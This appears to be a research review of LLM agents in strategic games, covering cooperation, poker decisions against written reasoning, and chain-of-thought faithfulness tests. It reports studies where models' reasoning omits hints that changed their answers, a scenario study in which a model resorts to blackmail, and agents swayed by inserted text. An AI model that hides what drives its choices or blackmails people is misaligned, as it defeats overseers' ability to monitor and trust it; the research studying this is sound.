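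*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested whom the models cooperate with in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just often enough to keep the other player cooperating, while never earning less than that player. The researchers also varied the partner's stated reputation and the expression on its animated face.

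The three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds overall, much like the older models, which ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. The reasoning models distinguished more sharply between partners, cooperating 91.2% of the time with generous ones and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The older models cooperated 74.4% of the time with generous partners, in an analysis that also included human players. The printed figure for their cooperation with extortionate partners, 33.4%, is probably a misprint, since it is identical to the figure for partners with a bad reputation.

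De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game" to test whether the models understood the payoffs. In this game, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, justified defecting by pointing to its partner's competitive reputation, which is irrelevant in this game. The reasoning models cooperated every time. Greater understanding can therefore increase cooperation when the payoffs favour it.

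This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the two groups of models differ in age, size and training. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but didn't ask the older ones to in the main runs. With lower thinking budgets, the newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so some of the improvement probably comes from training.

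### Horizon, messages and fairness

Changing the rules can have a much larger effect than turning reasoning on. In the two-agent version of Chupilkin's attack game, Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked when it did not know how long the game would last, but all 20 of its games ended in an attack when it knew there would be ten periods. Across all four models, 60 of the 80 games with a known length ended in the first period. This fits backward induction, which removes the reason to wait for the last period.

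Some reasoning models still cooperate at the end of a game. De Melo and colleagues found that in the last round against a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's expression. Models without built-in reasoning can also defect at the end. In Affonso's ten-round games, GPT-4.1 cooperated 47.1% of the time in round nine and 1.5% in round ten.

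Letting Chupilkin's agents send public messages reduced the share of games ending in an attack from 65% to 42.5%, although an agent could promise restraint and attack anyway. Arguments about trust and signalling rose from 5.1% to 14.0% of the private reasoning entries. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise.

The exchange of messages can't explain most of this effect. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but attacks in the first period had already fallen from 51 of 80 games to 33. That drop must have come from knowing that a public channel existed or from having to write something for it. The logged reasoning can't show which, because the response format put the action before the reasoning.

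*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) varied the horizon and the advice given to Gemini Pro agents in two games. In the Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's output lowers the profit on the other firms' output. In the resource game, agents pay what they bid and receive shares of a resource in proportion to their bids. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but keep 0.9.

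When the prompt asked agents to maximise profit in the current round only, they moved to the equilibrium. When it asked for the highest total over many rounds, they recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones. In the resource game, pairs of agents reached the cooperative outcome when the prompt explained the benefit of lower bids and told them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish exploitation.

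Under that prompt, one agent bid 0.1 against an opponent's 0.2 and earned about 0.57. It then decided to stay at 0.1 so that the opponent would lower its bid to match, citing the prompt's "Key Insight" in its reasoning. If the opponent stayed at 0.2, a bid of about 0.43 would have earned about 0.94 in the next round, so the agent was giving up immediate profit for later cooperation.

Yao and colleagues conclude that fairness is central to the agents' reasoning. They describe it with a formula that gives weight to other agents' payoffs and penalises acting differently from them. The weight on others shrinks as the end of the game approaches and drops almost to zero after an opponent defects. But the researchers derived these rules from the same reasoning and behaviour that the formula is meant to explain. The prompt had also recommended cooperation, so the experiment mainly shows that agents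 can follow a cooperative plan and gives little evidence of whether they would think of one themselves.

### When is defection a mistake?

In Li and Shirado's one-round game, a player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back whatever the others do, and each of the other three players also gets 50. Contributing therefore leaves the player 50 points worse off and the rest of the group 150 better off. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. A player maximises their own points by not contributing and the group's total by contributing. The prompt set neither aim, so the results show that the models behaved differently, but not that o1 made worse decisions.

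Defection can be a mistake even for a selfish agent when the game continues. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Tewolde and colleagues, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Their repeated version had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. By the same calculation as for Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, an agent whose partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects can expect 10 points from constant cooperation and 7 from constant defection.

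The low earnings of the o1 groups do not prove that each o1 agent was making this mistake. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less. A group of free-riders can earn little even though no member would gain by contributing alone. Researchers would need to change one agent's strategy and see how the others responded over the remaining rounds to find out whether o1's defection reduced its own earnings.

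Punishing a bad partner can also lower a player's own score. An extortionate strategy makes the two players' scores rise and fall together, with the extortioner gaining more. In a long game against a fixed strategy of this kind, a player scores highest by continuing to cooperate, so the reasoning models that cooperated with extortionate partners only 17.7% of the time probably lost points. Defecting that often could have helped them against an opponent able to learn from it, but the partners in this experiment followed a script.

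### Mechanisms that restored cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether changing the rules could make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. In one setup, agents played the game repeatedly with the same partner. In another, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's record, in some versions along with the records of that partner's earlier partners.

A third option was a mediator that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two delegating players then get 2 each, and a player who refuses to delegate gets at most 1. The last option was a contract that transfers points between players depending on what they do. If a lone defector must give its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is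 better whatever the other player does. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse-scoring ones.

| Rules | Average payoff, all six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
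| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, partner's record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Changing partners, longer chain of records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the mixed population. Selection in the simulation then reduced the share of models that did badly, which brought repetition up to nearly the same level without any model changing its behaviour. One of these weaker models was GPT-4o, which scored only 0.24 with a mediator. It sometimes recognised that one action was always better but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

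Reasoning made little difference here too. In repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. With a mediator, it scored 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without it. With contracts, it did slightly better without reasoning. When agents wrote out their reasoning, they most often justified cooperation by their own payoff and by equilibrium arguments. The same kinds of argument accompanied defection in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

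Reputation was the weakest mechanism, although in theory the longer chain of records can sustain full cooperation, as the other mechanisms can. Agents often cited uncertainty about their partners' intentions. Before any records existed, most models defected at high rates in the public goods game and one other dilemma. Agents also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

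## Does the decision follow from the reasoning the agent writes?

In the most detailed test of this question, poker-playing agents nearly always carried out the decision they had stated, but that decision often broke the rule they had just written down. How serious this failure is depends partly on the rule, because following it would not always have been good poker.

Poker is a good test of whether decisions follow from written reasoning because the reasoning contains numbers. If an agent writes down two probabilities and a rule for comparing them, these determine one action, and a program can check whether the agent took it. In the cooperation games, it is hard to tell whether a choice followed from the argument, because agents justified opposite choices with the same appeals to their own payoff.

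### Equity and pot odds

In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards, and all players share up to five more, with a round of betting at each stage. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). A player's equity is their chance of winning if everyone still in the hand shows their cards. If a call costs c and the pot already holds P, the pot odds are c/(P + c), which is the call's share of the resulting pot.

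A player who calls a bet of c for a pot of P wins P with probability e, the player's equity, and otherwise loses c. The average gain is eP − (1 − e)c, which is positive exactly when e is greater than the pot odds, c/(P + c). If a player must pay 10 to stay in for a pot of 50, the pot odds are 10/60, so calling makes money on average with any equity above 16.7%.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (June 2026), Yufeng Wang used these two numbers to produce a reference action for every decision. A program estimated the player's equity from 500 simulated deals. The reference action was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, call if the two were within 0.05, and otherwise raise. Wang calls this a simplified, fixed reference, since nobody can compute the exact equilibrium for a multiplayer game of this size.

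Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the reasoning model DeepSeek-v4-pro each played 200 hands. An earlier version of the study ran DeepSeek for only 50 hands, and some figures changed in the revision. One model filled all four seats at a table, each with a different prompt. The first prompt told the agent to make profitable decisions and reply with an action only. The second asked it to think step by step, the third gave it a cautious but aggressive playing style, and the fourth included a rule about equity and pot odds. In separate diagnostic runs, the agent had to write its equity, its pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines before acting.

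This design let Wang measure the step from the reasoning to the stated decision separately from the later step to the action.

### From the stated decision to the action

Agents almost always took the action they had decided on. The step-by-step prompt asked them to write their decision on its own line after a fixed tag. When Wang read the decision from that tag, the action contradicted it in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When a program instead inferred the decision by searching the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call", the apparent contradiction rate was 22% to 26%.

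Most of that difference came from the search program. It often took the last matching phrase as the decision, but agents also mention actions they reject. An agent might write that it should raise, since it would be best to call only against a stronger opponent, and the program would record a call. In the earlier version, the program found a decision in only 51% of Haiku's responses, 76% of Flash-Lite's and 44% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek wrote the longest reasoning, and the program measured 33.3% inconsistency in its 50-hand run, while the tags showed none.

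The low rate is fairly weak evidence that agents follow their stated decisions. The prompt placed the tagged decision just before the action, so the test mainly measured whether a model can repeat a word it has just written. An agent that announces a plan and acts several rounds later has more chances to depart from it.

Studies of other properties of reasoning have the same measurement problem. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) checked whether the reasoning acknowledged a planted hint in 10,276 cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to the search raised the rate to 82.6%, while a single, stricter model judge gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models when the search and panel were combined, but seventh under the single judge. Rates from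 studies that used different methods therefore can't be compared directly.

### From the reasoning to the stated decision

The first step went wrong much more often. In the earlier version's diagnostic run, Haiku made 791 decisions and matched the reference action in 60.6% of them. Wang sorted the interpretable errors into three groups. In 65% of these errors, the agent had plausible inputs and the correct rule but stated a decision that did not follow from them. Another 19% came from a badly wrong estimate of equity, and 16% were borderline cases.

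In one logged hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Its written rule was to raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, which set the threshold at 0.217, but it called. The earlier version includes a hand with the same equity but pot odds of 0.25. There the agent correctly calculated a threshold of 0.30, then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it and called.

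Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. In the earlier data, when the agent misapplied the rule, the equity it stated was on average 0.22 above the threshold for raising, and more than 0.10 above it in 76% of cases. In the revised version, 99.5% of Haiku's misapplications were in the cautious direction, meaning that the agent called, checked (declined to bet) or folded when the rule required a raise. Wang concludes that a vague sense of caution overrode the calculation.

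The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. Raising is the most aggressive action, so any departure from an instruction to raise counts as cautious. The rule probably requires a raise very often, in which case even random mistakes would look cautious. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule, read literally, requires the agent to bet with any equity above 0.05.

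When Wang ordered Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. About half of them therefore seem to have come from the agent treating the rule as optional. The rest persisted despite the order, and are harder to explain except as failures to reason from the stated rule. DeepSeek had a different mix of errors, so Haiku's pattern may not apply to other models.

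### When overriding the rule is good poker

The diagnostic prompt dictated the wording of the rule, and the agent had to copy it onto the third line whether or not it fitted the hand. Calling with an equity of 0.42 was still an error by the definition of validity used so far, because the decision contradicted a rule the agent had written down. But an expert forced to copy out a crude rule might also ignore it.

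The rule is crude because pot odds can be used to decide whether to call or fold, but not whether to raise, which depends on how often opponents fold and what they hold when they don't. Suppose the agent with an equity of 0.42 must pay 10 to call into a pot of 50, and could instead raise by another 20 against a single opponent. With no further betting, calling earns an average of 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2. If the opponent matches the raise, the agent has paid 30 for a 42% chance at a pot of 100, which earns an average of 12. If the opponent folds, the agent wins the 50 already in the pot.

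On these figures, raising beats calling if the opponent folds more than about 8% of the time. But opponents who stay in after a raise tend to have good cards. If the agent's equity against those opponents is only 0.35, the raise is worthwhile only if the opponent folds about 23% of the time. Against three opponents, an equity of 0.42 would make the raise profitable even if they all matched it. Equity and pot odds alone don't distinguish between these situations, so some of the agent's overrides may have been better than the reference action.

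Wang also argues that giving agents the rule does not help them follow it. Under the prompt that included a rule, Haiku matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions and Flash-Lite in 49.3%, at or near the bottom of the four prompts. But the instruction in that prompt was to fold when equity was below the pot odds and to "call or raise" when it was above them. An agent that always called when its equity was higher would have obeyed the prompt and still been marked wrong whenever the reference action was to raise. Agents also had to give an action without any written reasoning. The diagnostic run is a fairer test because its prompt included the threshold for raising. Haiku scored 60.6% there, no better than when it was simply told to think step by step.

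Asking for a chain of thought made a clear difference only for Haiku, which matched the reference in 61.0% of decisions with the step-by-step prompt and 53.1% with the minimal one. If the decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty. Flash-Lite scored 56.9% with the step-by-step prompt and 55.9% with the minimal one. DeepSeek also showed almost no difference, but it is a reasoning model and probably reasoned under both prompts. The agents also faced different decisions, since one that folds early avoids the harder choices later in the hand. A higher score does not necessarily mean better poker, because the reference rule recommends so many raises.

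### Knowing and doing

Researchers often call this kind of failure a "knowing-doing gap", a label that covers both of Wang's steps. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reported such a gap in poker, with scores for agreement between reasoning and action ranging from 1.53 out of 2 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini.

Every model scored higher for agreement than for factual accuracy or the soundness of its reasoning. In the simpler of the two poker games, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.18 for factual accuracy and o4-mini scored 1.56. With 20 samples per model, o4-mini's agreement score of 1.85 in that game implies a mismatch in two or three hands, depending on how many points each mismatch lost. These results fit Wang's finding that agents mostly do what they have decided to do, and that the larger problems come earlier.

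The model that judged agreement may also have missed some mismatches. The researchers checked it on 20 expert-style samples, and it gave them all full marks. This shows that it recognises good reasoning, but not whether it detects contradictions. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six model judges of poker explanations with a fixed rule-based check and found rank correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the judges read the explanations while the rule-based check used only the decisions. Before the first shared cards appeared, the agents' explanations mostly fitted their actions and the state of the game. After that, they much more often contained contradictions or left out relevant beliefs.

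A hand printed in the professional-poker study shows how hard it can be to judge whether an action follows from the written reasoning. The researchers describe Qwen2.5-3B as reasoning that it should fold a weak hand and then raising. In the printed response, however, the model concludes that raising is best and raises. Its reasoning is poor, because it calls an unsuited two and ten a "suited connector", but its action matches that reasoning.

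The other hand, from GPT-4o, contains a real contradiction. The model held a king and a ten, which would win about 60% of the time. It argued that the hand was too weak to continue profitably and that folding would save chips. Its last sentence then said the optimal decision was to call, but the model folded. The fold matched the argument, and the stated decision contradicted both. A check that compares only the last sentence with the action would miss this and report a failure to carry out a decision. The model may have settled on folding before it wrote that sentence. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that the action gpt-oss-20b preferred in a navigation task typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning.

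An earlier study, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), tested separately whether a model knew the right choice and whether it made that choice. In the task, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A standard method scores each option by its average payoff so far, plus a bonus if the agent has rarely tried it. The researchers had the model compute these scores, and counted it as knowing the answer if it gave the highest score to the right option. They then checked whether it chose that option. Deb and Krishnan (2026) report in *STOCKTAKE* that the model's rationale was correct for 87% of decisions, but that the model still tended to pick the best option among those it had already tried.

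Deb and Krishnan found a similar gap in newer models. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks in 50 scenarios. Every week, the agent saw noisy signs of hidden problems, such as a congested port or a surge in demand, and had to write a rationale with its order. In their rationales, the agents identified 84% to 88% of the problems, typically within a week. Yet on average DeepSeek and Grok scored worse on cost than a fixed ordering rule that didn't use the signs.

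In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly recognised that the port was congested. Six weeks later it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing by sea because 104 units were already on their way, even though the congestion it had identified was holding them up. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake after correctly diagnosing a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It ordered 80 units on top of 117 in transit, although demand was about 20 a week, and was still paying for storage after the canal reopened. The failures in this task were not all cautious, whereas nearly all of Haiku's failures in poker were. Each model played each scenario only once, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

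### Solvers and expert rules

One remedy is to let the agent consult a program that computes the answer. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* introduces ToolPoker, which trains a model to query a poker solver, a program that approximates equilibrium play. A single query returns a recommended action and figures such as the player's equity. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning with solver queries added. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the solver's action, following the required format and making successful queries.

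The table compares versions of this model in Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. The first three columns are the judge's scores out of 2, and the last is the result of 100 games against a near-equilibrium program.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Sound principles | Factual accuracy | Reasoning matches action | Chips won or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poker training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
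| Poker training, no solver | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34.0 |
| Solver, no reward for choosing its action | 1.89 | 1.08 | 1.45 | −54.5 |
| Solver, full training | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 | −3.0 |

Training without a solver made the model sound more like a professional, but improved its factual accuracy much less. In one hand, it wrote that calling was optimal when the prompt showed that calling was not allowed. Full training with the solver nearly eliminated factual errors and losses. Up to 14 chips can change hands in a single game, so a loss of 3 chips over 100 games is close to breaking even.

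Access to a solver was not enough by itself. Without the reward for choosing the solver's action, the model's actions matched its reasoning less often than before any poker training, and it lost almost as many chips. Even after full training, it sometimes described the hand to the solver incorrectly or did not follow the solver's recommendation. The solver helped mainly by replacing the model's own step from reasoning to decision with a calculation that the model had learned to follow. That gives little evidence that the model would reason better without the tool, and most negotiations have no solver to consult.

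Expert advice can also help without a solver. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that models know many poker principles but often apply the wrong one to a hand. Their program identifies the situation, adds only the relevant expert guidance to the prompt, and narrows the choice to reasonable actions. The models played against the near-equilibrium player from *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which tests each model over 5,000 hands and adjusts the results for luck. With this help, average losses per hand fell from 0.132 to 0.057 of the big blind (a standard compulsory bet) for GPT-5.5, from 0.204 to 0.080 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.170 to 0.087 for Claude Opus 4.7, although the last figure has a wide margin of error.

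These gains can't all come from better reasoning, because the program also removed bad options and described the cards for the model. The description matters because the model can misread its cards. In one hand without such help, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours among the shared cards, but wrote that it had a king and a queen and no pair. Treating the hand as worthless would follow logically from that misreading.

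## Does the written reasoning show what produced the choice?

An agent's written reasoning usually shows only part of what produced its choice. Editing the reasoning often changes the agent's action, so the text has some influence. But the text can omit things that altered the choice and include long passages that made no difference. It is a better guide when a task is so hard that the model can't do it without writing out the steps.

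Reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough to establish that it is faithful. A seller swayed by a low opening offer may write exactly the same reasons as one who would have accepted the same price anyway. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the suspected influence (here, the opening offer), editing the reasoning itself, or looking for the agent's beliefs in the model's internal activity.

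### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, for instance by showing them worked examples in which the right answer was always the same letter. The models justified the biased answers without mentioning the bias. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure that later studies commonly use. The researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

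Anthropic applied this kind of test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models still did better than older ones, but warned that this does not make them highly faithful in absolute terms.

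How often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent's reasoning might therefore mention a misleading tip from another player but omit a useful one.

When a model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, it has sometimes just guessed correctly. In Anthropic's version of the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hint gave the correct answer to a multiple-choice question that the model had previously got wrong. The evaluation group METR asked the same model 198 multiple-choice questions twice without a hint (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). The model got 52 wrong the first time, and got 16 of those right the second time. If the prompt had included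 a hint and the reasoning had not mentioned it, the test would have counted those 16 answers as unfaithful. Anthropic's later work corrects for guessing, but METR doubts that it does so fully.

Zaman and Srivastava raise a different objection, that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a choice. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. For Llama 3.2 3B with the professor hint, this changed about 20% to 40% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced some answers even though it omitted the hint. For the other two models, the share was mostly below 20%. A later version of the study also covers reasoning models and again finds many explanations that fail the hint test but pass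 other tests.

They also found that when Gemma 3 4B explained itself 16 times, at least one explanation mentioned the professor nearly 90% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because someone reading an agent's log sees only one explanation. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 90% of the time. Extra attempts barely increased mentions when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a visual marker. An incomplete explanation is still a problem for a researcher who wants to know why an agent accepted an offer.

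### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues changed the model's written reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without half its reasoning, it did not need that half. They used paraphrasing to test whether the exact wording encoded hidden information that improved accuracy, and found little sign that it did.

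According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which re-examined earlier work, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its written reasoning more than both smaller and larger models. This may be because small models reason too badly to benefit from the steps, while large ones can answer many questions without them.

Jia and Mu tested the role of difficulty more directly. They took a model's correct solutions, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer, which they treat as a sign that it followed the error.

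| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma mostly ignored errors in easy problems and still reached the right answer. The kind of error can't explain the difference between easy and harder problems, because changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of school problems but 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems. The model trained to reason followed fewer errors and showed a less regular pattern. The gap between the tests is probably smaller than the table shows, since two people who checked a random sample found error rates of 0%, 15% and 24%, in the same order of difficulty.

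Tests that insert errors into a model's reasoning can also underestimate how much the model relies on that reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence of the model's reasoning with a handwritten one had little effect. Replacements generated by the model itself had much larger effects, and for some targets the blackmail or reporting stopped completely. The model often ignored handwritten text or quickly overrode it, perhaps because the text did not fit the surrounding reasoning.

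These tests measure whether the text affects the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. The swayed seller's sentence about the 400 available elsewhere could affect its decision and still leave out the opening offer. Conversely, a model might truthfully report a reason that it did not need to write down to reach its answer. Checking whether answers are correct cannot replace these tests, because *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks (a correlation of 0.09).

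### Editing the reasoning of agents that plan

The clearest test of this kind in a strategic game is *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The models played four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns. They wrote out possible moves, the opponent's replies and sometimes several further moves. The researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again.

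| Text deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The concluding decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The conclusion and all analysis of the main rejected move | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| The conclusion and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| As above, but keeping the chosen move's immediate consequences | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| As above, but also keeping the deeper lookahead | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly affected the choice, but almost all of that effect came from the part about immediate consequences. A reader of the full text might think the agent chose a move because of what it foresaw several turns later, but deleting that foresight would hardly ever have changed the move.

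A second analysis supports this result. Chen and colleagues fitted formulas that predict moves from the positions discussed in the reasoning. For every model they analysed, a formula that looked only one move ahead predicted better than one that used the whole sequence. Only the one-move formula was right on 1,236 turns, and only the whole-sequence formula was right on 512.

Deleting parts of the reasoning may understate the role of lookahead, because a paragraph about immediate consequences might already contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. The models also chose the same move in about 40% to 68% of cases even when all analysis of that move was deleted, perhaps because the reasoning usually began with a scan of the board for threats. Chen and colleagues could analyse only 14 of the 27 models in their tournament, because the companies behind the others release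 only summaries of the reasoning.

In the navigation task by Okcu and colleagues, the agent (gpt-oss-20b) had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced a choice, the agent's preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. In those cases, the announcement came too late to have caused the preference.

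The reasoning written before a choice could still strongly affect it. Okcu and colleagues showed the agent one situation with reasoning it had written for another. On average, the agent assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that fitted the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the action it had originally chosen for the current situation. They also added one sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct. This always changed the agent's preference when it was less than 70% confident, and did so 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

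An agent that readily follows inserted text is easy to mislead, and the fact that it follows the text doesn't show that its own reasoning is complete. In three examples, the agent chose to walk into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the wall blocked its path.

### Reading beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look for an agent's "beliefs" without relying on its words. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction, such as the probability that the opponent holds a particular card. Researchers set the weights using games where they know the true answer, without changing the language model, then test the probe on new games.

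In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu applied this method to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They took the numbers from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose an action. The three games each hid something that the agent had to infer:

- **Repeated two-action games (800 test trials).** The opponent chose between A and B with fixed probabilities. The probes estimated those probabilities and, in a separate test, the game's equilibrium.
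- **A simplified poker game (400 trials).** Three players each held one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The probes estimated an opponent's card.
- **The Chameleon (230 trials).** Four players each gave a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, did not know the word. The probes tried to identify the word and the chameleon.

In four of these five tasks, the decoded beliefs were more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions. The exception was the secret word, where decoding did poorly, probably because the researchers had no trained probe and instead compared the model's internal numbers with its representations of the candidate words.

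Training gave the other probes an advantage over the model. For the opponent's strategy, the researchers fitted the probe to about 2,600 games, while the model answered without such training. A probe might also compute the answer itself from the game history instead of detecting what the model has inferred. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar predictor on the raw game information given to Llama. It came close to the probe when estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past actions. But it did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was. For these two, at least, the probe was probably detecting something the model had computed.

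The models used this information poorly. In a further 1,000 repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given each decoded belief. Playing that action would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For example, suppose action A would earn an average of 4.8 against the opponent that the probe detects, and action B would earn 3.6. An agent that plays A 60% of the time and B otherwise earns 4.32 on average, so always playing A would earn it 0.48 more.

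A gain in 95% of games could include many tiny gains, because any chance of playing the worse action counts as a loss. But the conclusion held when the researchers considered only each model's most likely action, and the average losses were large. Llama achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have captured 96.2% of the remainder. The result applies only to the two-action games, since the researchers did not make the same calculation for poker or The Chameleon.

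### Biases and steering

Part of the loss came from Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best action, but gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was best. The preference followed the letter even when the prompt listed B first. A written explanation would probably omit this influence, since an agent is unlikely to say that it attacked because the option was called A.

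The models also represented some parts of the history more clearly than others. In round 15, the probes on Llama needed the least training to recover the opponent's first and most recent actions, and the most for those in the middle rounds. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit these primacy and recency biases by cooperating early and late and defecting in between. They did not test this, and information that is easier to decode may not influence the choice more. As games went on, the models' beliefs changed too little in response to new evidence.

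The researchers tested influence directly through steering, which means adding numbers to the model's internal activity to push it towards a particular belief. For example, they might push a poker agent towards believing that its opponent holds a high card, then compare its play with its play when the opponent really does hold one. In the repeated games, steering moved the agents' play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It worked no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker or for the models in The Chameleon, where the researchers again lacked a trained probe.

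The effect may be weak because the model holds an accurate belief but fails to use it, or because the probe captures only one part of a more complicated representation that guides the choice. Okcu and colleagues faced the same uncertainty. When they added a direction associated with an action, the model took the intended action in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as when they added a random direction, although editing the written reasoning worked well. The payoff calculation by Sobotka and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on steering.

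### What changed with reasoning models

These results provide little evidence about chain of thought, because the main prompt for the repeated games told the model to reply with only a single letter, so it wrote no reasoning before it acted. When the researchers asked for its beliefs, they again required an immediate answer. The gap they found is therefore between information inside the model and a brief report. A model allowed to reason first might have reported its beliefs more accurately and acted on them better.

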